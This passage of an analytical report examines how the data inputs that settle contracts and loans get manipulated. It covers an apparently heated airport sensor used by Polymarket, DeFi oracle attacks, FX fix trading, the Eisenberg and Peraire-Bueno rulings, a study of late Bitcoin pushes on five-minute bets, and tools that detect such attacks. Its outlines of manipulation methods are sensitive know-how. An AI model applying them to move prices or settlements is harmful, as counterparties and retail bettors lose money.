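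None of this proves that anybody heated the sensor. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. The police were still investigating in late April. Bettors online guessed, perhaps correctly, that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer.

If somebody did heat the thermometer, it correctly measured warm air and the weather service published the reading. A better oracle using the same station would not have helped, but a comparison with neighbouring stations would have exposed the anomaly the same evening.

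Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, from 19 April. The result still depends on a single sensor, so someone could change it by tampering with the one at Le Bourget.

Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather intelligence firm HD Rain, was among those who reported the odd data. His firm certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport. This insurance pays out when a measurement passes an agreed level, with no proof of loss required. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the readings. When many contracts share an input, there is more to gain from manipulating it, but more people would notice. A sensor that serves one private contract has no crowd of bettors and no one like Hallali to report odd readings.

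The bettor, if the bettor did heat the sensor, was an outsider with no commitment to get out of. An insurer that owes money whenever the station passes 30°C has a motive to keep the reading low, and on a hot afternoon it could shade the sensor. Shading the sensor takes no more skill than heating it, and the sums at stake might be larger.

Bettors may also try to change how a fact is reported instead of the fact itself. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. Unlike a paid reporter on an oracle network, who accepts that risk and posts a bond against it, a journalist whose article settles a contract never agreed to serve as its oracle and may not know about the contract until he is threatened.

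### Moonwell: the same damage without a manipulator

Borrowers at Moonwell, another lending program, lost their collateral in February 2026 because the program read a wrong price, and no report names anyone who manipulated it. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to a faulty price-oracle configuration that an AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, had co-written. The program greatly undervalued cbETH, a token that represents ether on deposit with Ethereum's validators, and a wave of forced sales followed. (The database's summary is itself machine-written, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.)

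If a program reads a borrower's $2,000 of collateral as worth $2, a $1,000 debt appears to far exceed it, and anyone may repay the debt and take the collateral. The borrower has kept every promise, as has a borrower whose lender pushed down the price.

A test before launch that compared the configured price with any public exchange should have caught the configuration error. Deeper markets or stronger authentication would not have helped. The Moonwell case also shows that a victim's loss reveals little about its cause. A party that wanted to undo its own promise could use a configuration error as an excuse, and others would have to prove that the error was deliberate.

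### A bank that traded ahead of its own benchmark

The closest recorded case of a party changing the data its own promise depended on comes from the currency market and involves no blockchain. In December 2011 a large international bank agreed to sell a corporate client about 2.25 billion pounds at the 3 p.m. fix, a benchmark exchange rate that data companies publish. The currency market has no closing price, so dealers and clients often use a fix instead.

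A dealer that has promised to sell pounds at the fix usually buys some beforehand to protect itself. But its buying pushes up the price, and the higher the fix, the more the client pays. If a bank buys 2 billion pounds at an average of $1.560 and the fix comes out at $1.563, the client pays $6 million more than the bank paid for the pounds.

According to WilmerHale's account of the case, the bank's traders began buying pounds before the client had placed its order, and they bought more than the order required. They bought 1.2 billion pounds in the last six minutes before 3 p.m., and the fix was the highest price of the day. The bank earned about $7 million from the transaction, about a third of a cent per pound. Mark Johnson, its former head of foreign-exchange trading, had also bought pounds beforehand for one of the bank's own trading accounts.

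In 2017 a jury convicted Johnson of wire fraud, and he served a two-year sentence. Prosecutors argued that he had implicitly told the client that the bank would not deliberately push up the price, and so had deprived the client of pricing information that was central to the deal. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that wire fraud covers only traditional forms of property, and a federal appeals court later overturned Johnson's conviction. The appeals court also thought the prosecutors' other theory, that he had misused the client's confidential information, was very weak, because the bank had expressly denied owing the client any duty of loyalty and the trader who carried out the purchases had done so as he normally would.

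The court based its reversal on what the fraud statute protects and did not have to decide whether the purchases had raised the fix. The case is a closer parallel to commitment programs than the thefts are. The bank was a known company with a reputation, and its trading affected the figure that settled its own promise. It also had an honest reason for much of that trading, as a committing party that does ordinary business in the market its program reads often will.

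### What the courts said about Eisenberg

In January 2023, federal prosecutors in New York charged Eisenberg with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, and a jury convicted him on all three counts in 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions.

The judge vacated those two convictions because the case had too little connection to New York, although he found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO to get the loans. Eisenberg had not been in New York, and prosecutors could connect the case to the city only through one Mango user who lived there and a technology supplier to one of the exchanges. WilmerHale notes that prosecutors elsewhere could in principle bring the manipulation charge again. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported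 that the Justice Department then had to decide whether to pursue him further on those counts.

The wire fraud ruling matters more for commitment programs. Wire fraud requires a material false statement, meaning one that could affect the victim's decision. Subramanian found that Mango Markets had no rules against manipulation, no formal requirement that borrowers repay, and no requirement that they keep enough collateral. The prosecutors argued that by borrowing, Eisenberg had implicitly represented that his collateral was valuable and its price unmanipulated. The judge disagreed because the platform had measured the price itself and Eisenberg had told it nothing untrue.

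DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge on the button Eisenberg pressed: "There was just the word 'borrow.'" The judge wrote that the platform could as easily have labelled it "access collateral", and that nothing at trial showed that pressing it created a duty to repay.

On this reading, Eisenberg was never a committing party, because he made no promise, and anything that looked like one only described what the program would do.

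The prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that the judge had ignored evidence. They said the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and cited Mango's user guide, which required borrowers to pay interest and keep a figure called the health ratio above zero until they had repaid. They also argued that the algorithm was no different in kind from the software banks use to approve loans, and that people controlled it and could pause it, as they did after the attack.

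The user guide is probably the prosecutors' best point, because it counters the judge's claim that no such terms existed, but it may not be enough. An instruction to keep a ratio above zero can be read as an obligation, or as a warning about when the program will sell the borrower's collateral. Most lending programs' documentation is written as a warning, and a borrower who treats the forced sale as the agreed consequence of default can cite it.

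WilmerHale points out a limit on the defence that "the code allowed it". A platform's design can help define what its users may expect of one another, so it bears on whether conduct there was fraudulent. It has no bearing on what a person does to prices on other exchanges, and the court judged Eisenberg's purchases of MNGO by their effect on the wider market. Manipulating an input usually requires acting outside the program, where different rules apply, as in the cases of the carrier's iced thermometer and the airport sensor that may have been heated.

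Two financial regulators also sued Eisenberg in civil court in January 2023 (Law360, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Eisenberg*; Law360, *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Eisenberg*). Both regulators investigated Mango too, and by September 2024 Mango's governing members had agreed to offer $500,000 to settle one of the investigations. A separate contract suit began in federal court in Wyoming in January 2026 (Law360, *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al*, 2026). An acquittal for fraud does not settle what a borrower owes, because a lender that sues for its money does not have to prove a crime.

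### A signature that promised nothing

A second judge in the same New York district relied on the Eisenberg ruling in November 2026. Another law firm's analysis, Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), describes the prosecution of the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno over about $25 million they took from automated traders on Ethereum in April 2023.

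The traders ran sandwich bots, which buy a token just before somebody else's large order and sell it once that order has raised the price. The brothers sent eight bait orders to attract the bots. They also ran a validator and waited for its turn to propose a block. A relay, a service that passes finished blocks from builders to validators, keeps a block's contents secret until the validator signs the block's header, so the validator cannot steal the trades inside. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero, so no valid block could carry it. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* reports that the relay did not check those fields and handed over the contents. The brothers then built their own block, which kept the bots' purchases and replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

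The relay acted on an input it had not verified, the signature of the party it was meant to bind, though no price was manipulated. After a jury failed to agree in November 2025, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers a year later. She found that the false fields could not have influenced the relay, because it never checked them. She also found no proof that a validator's signature promises a valid block. The signature might equally commit the validator either to propose the block or to pay the penalty of about 1 ether.

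Economists would recognise that second reading as a description of a bond, without the moral language. If the law adds no further penalty because the party never promised anything more, the bond is the counterparty's only protection, and a party that would gain $25 million by forfeiting it will do so.

A program that measures everything itself, or checks nothing, receives no statement from the other party, so that party has nothing to lie about. Designers of these systems have tended to see this as a strength because it removes the need for trust, but in both rulings it left the victims without a false statement to point to. The counterparty could ask for a statement, such as a written declaration that the committing party will not trade in the reference market, directly or through others, while the commitment lasts. The charges against Eisenberg and Johnson did not rest on an express promise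 of that sort.

These are rulings by trial judges about one criminal statute in one country, and the appeal in Eisenberg's case challenges the first of them. They do not establish that manipulating an input is lawful. But a counterparty would be unwise to assume that a court will supply terms the code left out.

### Attempts that failed and manipulation that nobody noticed

Failed attacks are rarely reported. An attack that the network cancels leaves only a record that few people read, and programs whose inputs are hard to manipulate produce no reports either. The cases above therefore cannot be used to estimate *p*, the chance that a falsification succeeds, or to establish which safeguards work. YieldBlox's averaged price failed, but many other lenders may have defeated unreported attacks with the same kind of average.

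The reports also depend on who wrote them. Halborn sells security services, the prosecutors wanted a conviction, and both SC Media accounts summarise another outlet's reporting. The direction of the attack and the rough size of the loss are probably right in each case, but details such as YieldBlox's two trade prices are less certain.

Manipulation that goes unnoticed is harder to allow for. The airport reading drew attention because it rose by five degrees in 12 minutes on a cooling evening, after unusually heavy betting. If the true maximum had been 17.9°C and a contract had depended on the temperature reaching 18°C, a tenth of a degree would have been enough, and no meteorologist would have remarked on it. Similarly, a borrower whose loan is close to triggering a forced sale may need to raise the price of the collateral by only 1% for an hour to avoid the sale. The hundredfold increases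 at YieldBlox and Tectonic were obvious because the attackers wanted everything in the pool and did not expect to be identified.

A company that wants to get out of a promise, by contrast, has customers, perhaps a regulator, and a strong preference for a small movement that looks like ordinary business. Manipulations of this kind are therefore probably underrepresented in the record. The bank's purchases before the fix were one example. Its client complained about the price, but prosecutors did not bring charges until 2016, almost five years after the trade.

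## Observations of whole markets: how often inputs are manipulated and what stops it

Researchers can look for unreported manipulation by checking every settlement in a market for the traces it would leave. Dai and colleagues did this for a betting contract on Polymarket, in a study last revised on 23 November 2026.

Earlier research gave little cause for worry because, as they recount, attempts to distort the odds in prediction markets had only brief effects. But that research covered events such as elections, where a trader can move the odds without changing the result.

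### A bet that settles every five minutes

Polymarket's contract is a bet on whether Bitcoin will cost at least as much at the end of a five-minute window as at its start. An "Up" share pays $1 if it does, and a "Down" share pays $1 otherwise. A new round opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled each round by comparing one reading of a Chainlink feed at the start with one at the close.

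One Up share and one Down share together always pay $1. The two holders fund that dollar between them, so each has in effect promised their stake to the other if the price moves against them. A Down holder who sells Bitcoin just before the close to push its price down is escaping that promise. These traders resemble a committing party more than most of the thieves in the case reports do, although their promises last only minutes and some may have made them just to manipulate the price.

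The Chainlink feed combines prices from many exchanges, but a trader may still be able to move it by trading on one, because arbitrageurs keep the exchanges' prices close together. Binance, the largest exchange, stays within about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the feed. In the median round, Bitcoin ended only 6.6 basis points from where it started, so a small push can often change the result.

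A manipulator only has to move the price of Bitcoin slightly in the last few seconds of a round, not outweigh five minutes of trading. In the median round, about 105,000 shares changed hands on Polymarket, against $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. A counterparty who compared those amounts might have wrongly thought the contract safe.

### What changed when the contract launched

Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues used the launch as a natural experiment, comparing Binance trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any contract of this kind, with trading from the launch to 8 April 2026. They divided each five-minute period into 30 ten-second intervals and measured the net order flow in each, which is the amount eager buyers traded minus the amount eager sellers traded.

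After the launch, order flow in the last ten seconds of a round, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher than in 2025. The typical price change in those seconds was 15% larger. About a tenth of that change reversed in the next ten seconds, which had not happened before. Such reversals are more typical of price moves caused by hurried buying than of moves caused by news.

Many other things could have changed between October and February, so a comparison within the later period is more convincing. In about 6% of rounds, the Up share cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so a small push to Bitcoin's price could still decide the result. The jump in order flow in these rounds was 3.9 times the jump in the others, and a quarter of the price change reversed. People who trade Bitcoin for unrelated reasons have no reason to trade more heavily when a Polymarket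 bet is close.

The other three quarters of the change did not reverse within the half minute measured. This average includes both deliberate pushes and ordinary price moves, which would not reverse at all, so we cannot tell from it how long the effect of a push lasts.

### Which rounds were manipulated?

To find the rounds most likely to have been manipulated, Dai and colleagues divided the order flow in each round's last ten seconds by the typical flow in its first 25 slices. They labelled as manipulated the tenth of rounds with the highest ratios (16.11 or more), which came to 1,613 of 16,073. The ratio does not use the share price or the round's result.

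The table covers the rounds in which the late trading went against the side the market favored.

| Favorite's price ten seconds before the close | Underdog wins, ordinary rounds | Underdog wins, late push in its favor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% |

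The last column comes close to an estimate of *p*, the chance that a falsification succeeds. In the bottom row, an underdog share that costs 5 cents is worth about 34 cents on average if a large push is coming.

A large late trade moves the price whatever its motive, though, so the table shows that late trading can decide the result, but not that anyone intended it to. The rounds where the favorite already cost 90 cents or more suggest that many of the labelled rounds contain no deliberate push. In those rounds, 300 of the 604 pushes supported the favorite, but in Dai and colleagues' own model, a manipulator whose side is already winning does not push. We would expect an even split like this from trades unrelated to the bet.

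The other detail comes from later in the year, after Polymarket changed its settlement rule and removed most of the reason to push. Even then, 6.2% of rounds passed the 16.11 threshold, compared with 10.3% in the 79 days before the change. If the 6.2% is background, deliberate pushes affected roughly 4% of the earlier rounds, or about 12 a day. This estimate is rough because the Bitcoin market was busier after the change, which by itself lowers the ratio, and some pushes may have been too small to pass the threshold. But it is a better guide to how often people manipulated the price than the original tenth, which the researchers chose by convention.

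### Who gained and who paid

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can calculate what each wallet (a blockchain account) won or lost. Dai and colleagues classed a wallet as a manipulator if it took part in at least five of the labelled rounds and made at least $2,000 in them overall.

| Group | Wallets | Labelled rounds | All other rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulators | 821 | +$8.2m | +$0.1m |
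| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6m | +$3.1m |
| Retail and others | 242,107 | −$7.6m | −$3.2m |

The retail group lost more in the labelled tenth of rounds than in all the others combined. The $7.6 million averages about $31 per wallet in the group over eight weeks, an amount few people would have investigated.

The market makers' loss in the labelled rounds fits the model less well, because the model predicts that the dealer who sells the contract shares in the gains from manipulation. The market makers' share may be part of the $3.1 million they earned in the other rounds, mixed with their ordinary profits.

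The classification also selects for winning, so some of the 243,000 wallets would pass both tests by luck. Lucky wallets would break even in other rounds, as the classified wallets did. Stricter and looser cut-offs gave totals of 151 to 2,276 wallets and $4.1 million to $10.0 million in profit, although most of the money came from the retail group every time.

A trader who saw the push on Binance and quickly bought the winning side would also count as a manipulator. But in rounds that somebody pushed upward, the 821 wallets accumulated Up shares steadily from the start, which looks more like planning than reaction.

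These profits leave out Polymarket's fees and the cost of moving the Bitcoin price. Net order flow in the last ten seconds of a labelled round averaged $1.7 million, and the manipulators earned $5,096 per labelled round. If all that flow was theirs, buying the Bitcoin and selling it again had to cost less than about 0.3% of the amount bought for the scheme to be profitable. A large trader could plausibly trade at that cost, but even a cost of 0.2% would take two thirds of the profit.

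### Could it have been hedging?

A dealer who has sold Up shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and may buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. If many dealers did this just before the close, they could push the price past the starting level without meaning to.

Dai and colleagues reject this explanation partly because of the rounds that were nearly decided. They argue that when a share costs more than 90 cents, its price barely responds to Bitcoin, so the dealer has almost nothing to hedge. But Bitcoin typically moves by about 2 basis points in the last ten seconds. If those moves follow a bell curve, a rise of one basis point adds about 20 cents to an Up share at 50 cents, about 9 cents to one at 90 cents and about 1 cent to one at 99 cents. A dealer might therefore still have had something to hedge in many of the rounds in the table's bottom row.

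Their argument from timing is better. The dealers' exposure grew steadily through each round, but net order flow on Binance stayed close to zero until the last minute, and almost all of it came in the last ten seconds. Dealers who hedged as their exposure grew would have bought earlier.

This leaves the possibility that a dealer waits until the end to hedge. Dai and colleagues reply that the dealers together were short about 1,350 shares, so they could lose at most about $1,350, and nobody would protect that with a $1.7 million trade. The trade's size alone doesn't rule it out, because the textbook hedge is that large on the same bell-curve assumption. At even odds, dealers who are short 1,350 shares lose about $270 for each basis point that Bitcoin rises, and they would need $2.7 million of Bitcoin to offset that loss. The hedge is implausible because buying and reselling $1.7 million of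 Bitcoin at a cost of 0.08% would use up the whole $1,350, so a sensible dealer would accept the risk.

Deliberate pushing of the price is the more likely explanation for the close rounds. Dealers might instead have been hedging larger positions elsewhere, which Polymarket's records would not show, but Kalshi, a large regulated competitor, offered no five-minute contract at the time. Hedging would have harmed the holders of the losing shares just as much.

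### Longer contracts

Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute version of the bet, settled on the same feed, since October 2025. These contracts end only on the quarter hour, so Dai and colleagues compared quarter-hour closes with other five-minute marks, before and after the fifteen-minute launch. This removes the effect of habitual trading on the quarter hour. The fifteen-minute contract raised order flow in the last ten seconds by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute one. The fifteen-minute contract had no detectable effect on the price, and there was no reversal.

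This fits the paper's model, in which longer contracts leave fewer close rounds. Ten seconds before the end, fewer than 4% of fifteen-minute rounds were still close to even, compared with about 6% of five-minute rounds.

It is also possible that few traders had learned the trick by then. This comparison ends the day before the five-minute launch, and order flow in the close fifteen-minute rounds rose by only about 27% more than in the others. After the launch, when only the fifteen-minute contract was close to even at a quarter-hour mark, order flow rose late by about three times as much as at marks where neither contract was close, and more of the price move reversed. That result rests on 132 rounds, but it suggests that a longer contract gives manipulators fewer opportunities without making each one harder to exploit.

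A party with a single promise that settles once has only one chance to manipulate the price, and the price may be far from the threshold at that moment. A borrower can cheat more easily, because a lending program checks the price continually and the borrower can act on any day when the loan is close to a forced sale.

### Settling on an average

The first version of the study appeared on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July. Polymarket announced a rule change on 30 July. It settled the five-minute contract on 30-second averages of the Chainlink price from 7 August, and on 60-second averages from 14 August.

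Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before 7 August with the 79 days from 14 August. They reclassified wallets in the earlier period, identified 921 manipulators, and followed the same wallets into the later period.

| Measure | Single reading, 20 May–6 August | 60-second average, 14 August–31 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late order flow, compared with 2025 | +30% | +13% |
| Late price change, compared with 2025 | +7% | no detectable difference |
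| Underdog wins with a late push, favorite at 90 cents or more | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Underdog wins in ordinary rounds, favorite at 90 cents or more | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of the 921 wallets in labelled rounds | $7.4m | $8,000 |

The fall in profits is the least reliable of these results. If their earlier success had been luck, wallets chosen because they had won would do worse in the next period even if nothing else had changed. A cleaner test would follow the 821 wallets from the spring into May, June and July, when the old rule still applied. Also, only 323 of the 921 wallets traded the contract after the change, and some of the others may have used the same method on other coins or platforms.

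Publicity may have scared off some traders, and late order flow had already fallen from 50% above its 2025 level in the spring to 30% above it in the early summer. But the effect in close rounds had hardly weakened by then. Before the change, the jump in close rounds was still 3.3 times the jump in other rounds, and after the change the two were no different.

The switch does not help distinguish manipulation from hedging, because a burst of hedging would also have faded. With ten seconds left, five sixths of the average is already fixed, so a dealer has much less left to hedge.

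The drop in the underdog's wins is a much more reliable finding. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because in the later period the researchers had to measure the favorite's price 60 seconds before the close, when the average begins. But under the new rule a late trade has less effect on the number that settles the bet, whatever the trader's motive.

A manipulator could respond by pushing the price for the whole minute. Dai and colleagues found up to about 9% more trading in some of the earlier slices, but the increase was not concentrated in close rounds. The rounds with the largest flow over the minute also moved no more money between groups than ordinary rounds did. Their data end after eleven weeks, which may be too soon to rule out a slower adaptation. Averages and closing auctions are already common on established exchanges. For example, the hourly event contracts of CME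 Group, a large futures exchange, settle on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds.

### Counting attacks on lending and trading programs

The Polymarket study covers one contract closely. Broader counts cover thousands of programs but usually include only the successful thefts.

Tim Hall and Remo Stieger searched 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains for attacks between February 2020 and July 2024. They found 254 attacks, which caused losses of $6.568 billion (Chowdhary, 2026, *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*). Of these attacks, 72 used flash loans and caused losses of $1.211 billion.

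Hall and Stieger sorted the 72 attacks into those on a program's price feed and those on flaws in its logic. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of the flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% afterwards. This does not necessarily mean that price manipulation became rarer, because the dates of one or two large thefts can shift the percentages a long way. The largest attack took $197 million and an attack on a voting system took $181 million, together 31% of all the losses.

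Sorting attacks into categories involves judgment. Suppose a lending program accepts shares in a fund as collateral and values each share by dividing the fund's tokens by the number of shares. If the fund holds 1,000 tokens and has issued 1,000 shares, and somebody donates another 1,000 tokens, the program values each share at 2 tokens instead of 1. One analyst could call this price manipulation because the lender acted on a distorted value, and another could call it a logic flaw because the formula ignored donations. That choice could raise or lower Hall and Stieger's percentages.

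The most often repeated count for 2026 comes from TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency. Its *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) records 32 price-manipulation exploits by the end of August, more than in any earlier year. They made up about one in eight hacks, up from one in 17 in 2022, but their share of the stolen value stayed flat. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) lists 207 hacks of all kinds in the first half of the year, up from 83 a year before.

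Hall and Stieger's trend and this one may be compatible, because the 72 flash-loan attacks exclude slower attacks such as the one on Tectonic. Lenders may have defended themselves against manipulation within a single transaction while still accepting thinly traded tokens as collateral. The Tectonic attacker borrowed 245 times the previous week's trading volume of the token used as collateral.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites 41 oracle manipulations for 2022 alone, which is harder to reconcile with TRM Labs' record. The two counts must define the attack differently. TRM Labs ranks the $285 million theft from the trading platform Drift among the year's exploits of manufactured or manipulated collateral, but leaves it out of its ranking of the largest price-manipulation exploits. The Drift attacker invented a token and faked its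 price history, but the decisive step was tricking the people who controlled the platform's keys.

Definitions affect reported losses even more. For Tectonic, TRM Labs gives the widely reported $75 million and mentions another estimate of $119.5 million, although the attacker kept only about $6 million after the rollback. BlockSec's *~$23M Lost* (2026) puts that week's total losses at about $22.7 million over five incidents, including Tectonic, so it must have counted far less than $75 million for the attack.

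Totals for "oracle-related" losses can also include attacks in which nobody moved a market. Drift and the $292 million KelpDAO theft account for over 90% of the total in *Exploits Targeting External Dependencies Have Cost DeFi Over $630 Million in 2026* (Albert, 2026). Albert writes for an exchange that advertises its independence from oracles. The KelpDAO attackers broke into the computers that reported events on another blockchain. They supplied a false input, like the forged price reports at Ostium, but did not manipulate a price.

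None of these counts includes the programs that read a manipulable price and were not harmed. Without knowing how many such programs there are, nobody can calculate how likely a given program is to be attacked in a year.

### What the blockchain does not record

A public blockchain records every trade, the wallets on both sides, and the profit, but not why anyone traded. Dai and colleagues inferred manipulation by the 821 wallets from timing, reversal and profit, and acknowledge that they did not observe intent.

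The bets in the alleged scheme are on the blockchain, but the Bitcoin trades are on Binance, whose public data show each trade but not the customer who made it. The study therefore also does not connect any winning wallet with a late purchase of Bitcoin. Binance could check its customers' records, and a regulator might be able to demand them.

The blockchain also doesn't record who owns a wallet, so the 821 wallets could belong to 821 people or to one firm. If a manipulator made $1,500 in each of 30 wallets, every wallet would fall below the $2,000 cut-off, and the study would count the $45,000 as retail profit. Some of the retail losses could also belong to manipulators who held both sides of the bet, as Eisenberg did at Mango Markets.

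A company that has made a promise could use the same gap. It can make the promise from one wallet and buy the reference asset through another, or through an exchange account that doesn't appear on any blockchain. Its counterparty might see the price jump just before settlement and fall back afterwards, but still be unable to prove who moved it.

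## Controlled tests of detection tools and AI judges

A counterparty may never prove who moved a price, so it would do better to find the weak input before relying on it. Unlike case reports and market counts, controlled tests let researchers count what a detection tool misses, because they know in advance which contracts have a flaw or which transactions were attacks.

Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. A tool that flags every contract has perfect recall but doesn't help anyone tell flawed contracts from sound ones.

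### Following a price to a payment

EGD Finance paid its customers rewards in its own token and read the token's price directly from the reserves of one pool. A customer due $100 would receive 100 tokens at a price of $1, but 10,000 if somebody had just pushed the price down to one cent. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the attack on EGD Finance to illustrate the simplest kind of flaw, in which a contract treats a pool's current state as a fair price.

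Taint analysis searches for such flaws in the code without running it. The tool

1. marks as tainted every value that an outsider can influence, such as a pool's reserves;
2. follows those values through each calculation, here from the reserves to the price, the reward and the payment;
3. looks along the way for a safeguard, such as an average, a limit on sudden changes or a second source;
4. reports any path that reaches a payment without one.

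*Detecting State Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts Using LLM and Static Analysis* (2025) introduced PriceSleuth, which uses a language model to find the lines that calculate a price. PriceSleuth then traces backwards to what the price depends on and forwards to where the contract uses it.

Tracing reveals where a number comes from but, like any reading of the code, not how large the pool behind it is.

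Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, built a taint-tracking tool on Slither, a widely used open-source contract analyser. Their tool looks for missing price checks, weak control over who can update or replace the oracle, unverified calls to other contracts, and careless reading of pool prices. They tested it on 52 contracts with such flaws and 108 audited contracts without them.

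They report a recall of 92.31%, a false-positive rate of 4.63% and a precision of 94.38%, at 128 milliseconds per contract. The recall and false-positive rate correspond to 48 flawed contracts found and five clean ones wrongly flagged. The reported precision is actually accuracy, the share of all 160 contracts that the tool classified correctly. The tool's precision is 48 of 53 alarms, or about 91%.

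Even the 91% figure overstates how often the tool's alarms would be right where flaws are rarer, because a third of the contracts in the test had a flaw. If someone scanned 10,000 contracts, of which 100 were flawed, the tool would raise about 92 correct alarms and 458 false ones at the same rates, so only one alarm in six would be real. Xiong and colleagues also drew both their rules and many of the flawed contracts from known attacks, so the test is weak evidence of how well the tool finds new kinds of flaw.

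The same paper tests a defence, but only in a Python simulation. A pool starts with 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, and an attacker sells 50 ether into it. An oracle that reads the spot price reports $889 instead of $2,000, while one that uses a time-weighted average price stays within 5% of the original price. A circuit breaker also suspends the price feed whenever the market price differs from the average by more than 10%. The simulated attacker makes one trade and does not respond to the defence.

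A borrower facing a forced sale might want to trip the breaker. In this pool, the borrower would have to pay in just under $10,000 and could take most of it back at once. With a 0.3% fee on each trade, this would cost about $60. If the lending program can't sell collateral while its price feed is suspended, the borrower would delay the sale without getting a false price accepted. A real crash could also trip the breaker, just when the lenders most need the program to sell.

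### Recognising an attack in a transaction

Some tools examine past transactions. *DeFiScope* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this partly with a language model. The tool first reconstructs the user's actions in a transaction, such as trades, deposits and loans. The model then extracts the price formula from the victim program's code and is given a list of which token balances rose or fell. It rates from 1 to 10 how credible it is that each token's price went up or down. The tool compares the results with eight attack patterns, one of which is a loan taken out after the price of the collateral has risen.

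Asking only for the direction of the change avoids arithmetic, which language models of that generation did badly. It also helps with programs with unusual pricing formulas. Such programs accounted for 44% of the 95 past attacks in the main test.

| Tool | What it examines | Attacks found, of 95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeFiScope | Transactions and price code, with a language model | 76 (80%) |
| DeFort | Transactions, for prices outside their normal range | 50 (53%) |
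| DeFiRanger | Transactions, for known sequences of trades | 49 (52%) |
| DeFiTainter | Contract code, by taint analysis | 34 (36%) |

The comparison is slightly unfair to DeFiRanger. Its code is not public, so Zhong and colleagues had to use their own rebuilt version on the attacks its creators had not tested.

The June 2024 attack on UwU Lend, which lost $19 million, shows why the direction of a price change can matter more than its size. UwU Lend took a spot price and an average price from each of five pools and valued a token at the median of the ten. The attacker lowered that median by only 4.2% at one point and raised it by 4.43% at another. DeFort missed the attack because it classified such changes as normal. Of the four tools, only DeFiScope detected it.

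Much of DeFiScope's success came from fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000 simulated trades in one ordinary pool for about $8. This raised the number of attacks found from 58 to 76. With the stronger GPT-4o, fine-tuning raised the number from 63 to 75.

Of the 19 attacks that DeFiScope missed, eight spanned more than one transaction, and the tool analyzes only one at a time. Another two required exact calculation, and one involved a token that did not follow the usual standard. In the remaining eight, the tool could not reach a verdict because the price code was not public (three cases) or did not compile (five).

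Attacks on lending programs had the lowest recall of any type. DeFiScope missed at least five of the 12, and none of the four tools found the $15.6 million attack on Inverse Finance in April 2022.

These gaps matter more when the manipulator is a committing party than when it is a thief. A thief with a flash loan must finish in one transaction, whereas a borrower trying to delay a forced sale can trade over several days. A company that writes its own commitment program can also decide whether to publish the code. Eight of the misses happened because the tool could not read or compile the code, even though nobody in the test was trying to prevent it.

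The 95 attacks were also already known. Zhong and colleagues drew their eight patterns from four earlier attacks, all of which are in the test set. DeFiScope still missed two of those four, one because the attack took two transactions and the other because the code would not compile. Public accounts of the attacks may also have been in the language models' training data, but the fine-tuning examples came from a single pool and contained no attacks.

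In a second test, closer to daily use, a security company supplied 968 suspicious transactions, and DeFiScope flagged 153 as price manipulation. Zhong and colleagues confirmed 147 of these (96% precision), including 81 that no security company had reported. They could not measure recall in this test because nobody knew how many of the 968 were price manipulation. The tool raised no false alarms on 96,800 ordinary transactions.

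DeFiScope took an average of 2.5 seconds per transaction. An attack that fits in one transaction is over by then, so a warning can protect only later victims. A warning would be more useful against slow manipulation, which the tool cannot yet detect.

### A wider set of attacks

Qian, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Review of Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, had noted that most tools were designed for single contracts, although a lending or trading system usually consists of several. Wu and colleagues then assembled a much larger test of 276 real attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, which had cost $524 million. They ran seven detectors on it, and the best found 50.4% of the attacks they evaluated. DeFiScope, one of the seven, therefore found at most 50.4%, compared with 80% on its own test set.

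Part of the drop comes from a broader definition. Wu and colleagues count any attack that distorts a value a program relies on, even when the distorted price is only a consequence of another flaw. In February 2026, for example, a badly written token called XDK removed its own tokens from a trading pool whenever somebody sold. An attacker kept triggering this until the remaining tokens looked very expensive, although the pool's formula worked correctly throughout.

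They sort the causes into four groups:

- the program trusts a price source that somebody can move, or that is out of date;
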